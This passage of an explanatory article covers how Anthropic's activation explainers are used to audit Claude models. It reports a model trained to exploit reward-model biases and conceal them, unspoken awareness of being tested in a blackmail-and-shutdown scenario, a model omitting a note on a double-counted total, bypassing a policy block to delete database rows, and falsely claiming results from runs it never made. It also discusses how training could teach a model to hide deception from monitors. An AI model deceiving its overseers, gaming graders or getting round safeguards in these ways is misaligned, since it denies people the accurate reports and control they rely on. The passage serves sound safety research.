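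h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. With Δ = (0, 0.1) and α = 0.5, the experimenter adds (0, 2.5), which gives (3, 6.5). The formula keeps only the direction of Δ, so even a tiny difference between the reconstructions can become a strong push.

At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions became incoherent, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

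The edits may have failed partly because of the layer. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with a rescaled version of the edited reconstruction, it had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an explainer for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that the explanation was wrong.

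Even a successful edit can be ambiguous, because adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem because the edited word has nothing to do with the expected output. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations at the end of the formula and steered the model with the average difference from five of them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind, and it never gave an answer that wasn't a number.

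This is better evidence that the explanation described something the model was using. But the behaviour is fragile. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. A "penalty" direction may also just make the model follow instructions more closely. An experimenter could test this by rewarding odd numbers while the user still asks for an odd number. If the edit changes which numbers the model treats as rewarded, the model should produce more even numbers. If the edit only makes it follow instructions more closely, the answers should stay odd.

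### The auditing game

These cases show what explanations can contribute when skilled researchers choose the examples. To measure the value of explanations more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an auditing game, in which an investigator has to find a motive that researchers trained into a model.

The target was a variant of Haiku 3.5. Its pretraining data included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, the networks that score responses during training. The biases ranged from favouring chocolate in recipes to disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. The motive connecting these behaviours is to get high scores from reward models.

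The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the game. Depending on the condition, it could prompt the target, read explanations, inspect the features of a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. The explainer and the sparse autoencoder were both trained on generic text that didn't include the invented documents.

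A report counted as a win if it established that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. Listing odd behaviours wasn't enough. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read explanations across the response, and found some that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. These explanations were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

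According to Anthropic, agents with explanations but no training data won 12–15% of the time. Agents without explanations won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one win would be 72–80% at the higher rates and at most 26% at the lower rate. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and someone would still have to identify the correct report.

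The results depended heavily on what data the agent could search.

| Training data available | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|
| None | Wins rise from under 3% to 12–15% |
| Pretraining corpus only | No benefit, because search alone does well |
| Pretraining and later training data | Wins rise, but search of the pretraining corpus alone does better |

Agents with only the pretraining corpus often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

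*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent commentary from May 2026, argues that Anthropic's headline comparison makes the method look better than it is, because explanations offer little when an investigator can run a keyword search. This is a fair complaint about how Anthropic presented the result, but the search worked because the motive came from documents that used the obvious words. Anthropic points out that real misalignment may come from very rare data, or from no particular data, and the condition without training data is closer to that situation.

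Three features of the set-up may make the explanations look more useful than they would be in a real audit. One is the grader, which the researchers adapted from an earlier study. They found that it gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it, then adjusted the rubric until it matched their own grades on 22 reports. The change is reasonable, since some correct reports would have failed under the old criterion. But it adds a way to succeed that mainly helps agents with explanations, so the size of the gap between agents with and without them depends partly on the rubric.

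The choice of layer also relied on inside knowledge. The successful explainer read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explainers for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read, and could conclude from the later one that the behaviours had no common cause.

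Finally, the explainer started as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained some information from the Oxford documents. Its mention of the study could have come from those weights rather than from the activation. The agent gets correct information either way, but the explainer could also mention the study when the target isn't using that knowledge. Running the same explainer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often this happens.

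Explanations also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to the motive behind it.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and may not mention its suspicion. In one Anthropic test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned testing, but a learned explanation described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

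To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader read their explanations. They counted the model as aware of being tested in a transcript if the grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 explanations. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding. The figure was under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. On seven of the sixteen evaluations, it exceeded 5% even though the model never mentioned being tested.

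Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the measure followed:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared the sixteen evaluations with real conversations. The measure was generally higher on the evaluations.
- **Steering.** They added a vector that represents being tested, or subtracted it. The measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations where they tried both.
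- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

The steering evidence is limited because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the explainer reads, so the explainer may just be describing that vector. The realism test doesn't have this problem, because only the text changes. But as Šekrst and Geld's objection implies, a model could recognise a benchmark's format without believing that anyone is testing it. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, though the phrase fits either interpretation.

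The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose that the grader flags 0.6% of explanations from one set of transcripts and 0.1% from another, and that the flags are independent.

| Explanations per transcript | Aware, if 0.6% are flagged | Aware, if 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 1% |
| 50 | 26% | 5% |
| 200 | 70% | 18% |

The same model could therefore seem aware in 6% or 70% of transcripts, depending on a sampling choice that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call arbitrary. In every row, though, the first set scores higher than the second. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A score of 26% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 26% of the time.

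The estimate of the background rate is also rough. The measure flagged 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. The result for SWE-bench Verified is well above that range, but a result of 6% or 7% might be just background.

The measure can also miss suspicion, so a low score doesn't rule out that the model suspected a test. On the blackmail test, the model openly said it might be in a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged. These statements took up a small part of very long responses, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed them. Even the explanations of tokens near these statements didn't mention testing.

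### Later system cards

Anthropic has since made explanations a regular part of its audits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes an automated version of the process. Behavioural monitoring first flags worrying transcripts. A Claude-based investigator then reads explanations of each one and looks for places where the model's internal state seems to differ from or go beyond its stated reasoning. Claude groups the findings into themes, and people review the results.

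In one case, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that counting two overlapping rule violations would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the note. The explanations suggest a motive for this omission. At the tokens where Opus 5 wrote its plan, they included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader.

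In another case, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a live database. The model used a workaround without asking, and explanations of the tokens just before it did so suggested that it believed the user had already approved the deletion. The transcript contains no such approval. If the model held this false belief, the remedy might be to make it check for approval. If it knowingly ignored the block, it would need a different remedy. But because the approval appears only in the explanation, it could also be a confabulation. To test this, an auditor could change "approved" to "refused" in the explanation, steer the model with the difference between the two versions, and see whether it still uses the workaround.

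Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists ten patterns from the same process. They include leaving out a caveat that the model considers important, and deciding on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. In one coding session, the model claimed that a new strategy for a browser game "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no way to run code, so the transcript alone proves the claim false. The explanations also described the model as inventing the experiment, which is evidence that it wasn't simply confused. Anthropic found the patterns consistent with earlier models and didn't consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

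These findings are leads for further investigation. They can't show how common any pattern is in the released model, since the transcripts came mostly from early versions of the models and Anthropic chose them because they already looked worrying. The investigator also had instructions to look for discrepancies, and a capable reader with hundreds of partly false explanations will probably find some. Running the process on a random sample of unflagged transcripts would show how often it reports a hidden motive where there is probably none.

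Anthropic has also tracked one of these themes, the model's awareness of graders, over time. The June card for Mythos 5 reports that this awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment, and that steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. These findings are much better evidence than a collection of striking quotations because they show that the pattern changes with conditions and affects behaviour.

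### Keeping explanations out of the target's training

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* argues that training the target until the explanations show no signs of deception would destroy the method's value for audits. Rewarding reassuring explanations would give the target the same incentive to hide its intentions as grading its chain of thought would.

Suppose a deceptive answer earns the target one point more than an honest one, and the developer subtracts two points whenever an explanation mentions deception.

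| Target's behaviour | Reward relative to honesty |
|---|---|
| Honest | 0 |
| Deceptive, and the explanation mentions it | −1 |
| Deceptive, and the explanation doesn't mention it | +1 |

The penalty makes honesty better for the target than visible deception, but hidden deception is better than both. Training may still lead to honesty if the target never happens to hide anything. But hiding might be simple. In the auditing game, an explainer for the wrong layer missed the motive even though the target did nothing to hide it.

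The developer would also lose the ability to notice deception from the explanations. Suppose that before this training, explanations mention deception in 60% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of honest ones. A mention then multiplies the odds of deception by 30, and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.4. If the target learns to keep deception out of the explanations entirely, the absence of a mention is equally likely for deceptive and honest transcripts, so it is no longer evidence either way.

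A related worry, which has some experimental support, is that a model can become easier to explain because its activations contain less information. Dingeto trained a model to reduce the distance between its activations and their reconstructions, and found that this removed information a probe had previously been able to read. RECAP also trains the target model, but it rewards readable facts whether or not they are reassuring.

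Developers can also create this pressure without putting explanations into a reward. If they train several versions of a model and release the one with the cleanest explanations, they may pick a model whose explanations fail to reveal its problems instead of one that has none. Correcting the mistranslated data in the Russian case was much safer, because the faulty examples were wrong regardless of the explanations. The developers could also judge the repair by whether the model still switched languages, without consulting the explanations again.

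Outsiders can't see any of this in the explanations, so *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* suggests that companies buying access to a model ask its developer which layer and data the explainer was trained on, whether the auditors read the tokens where behavioural tests had found problems, and whether anything from the explanations has entered the model's training. Unless the developer can answer the last question, it can't offer explanations that show no problems as evidence that the model is safe.
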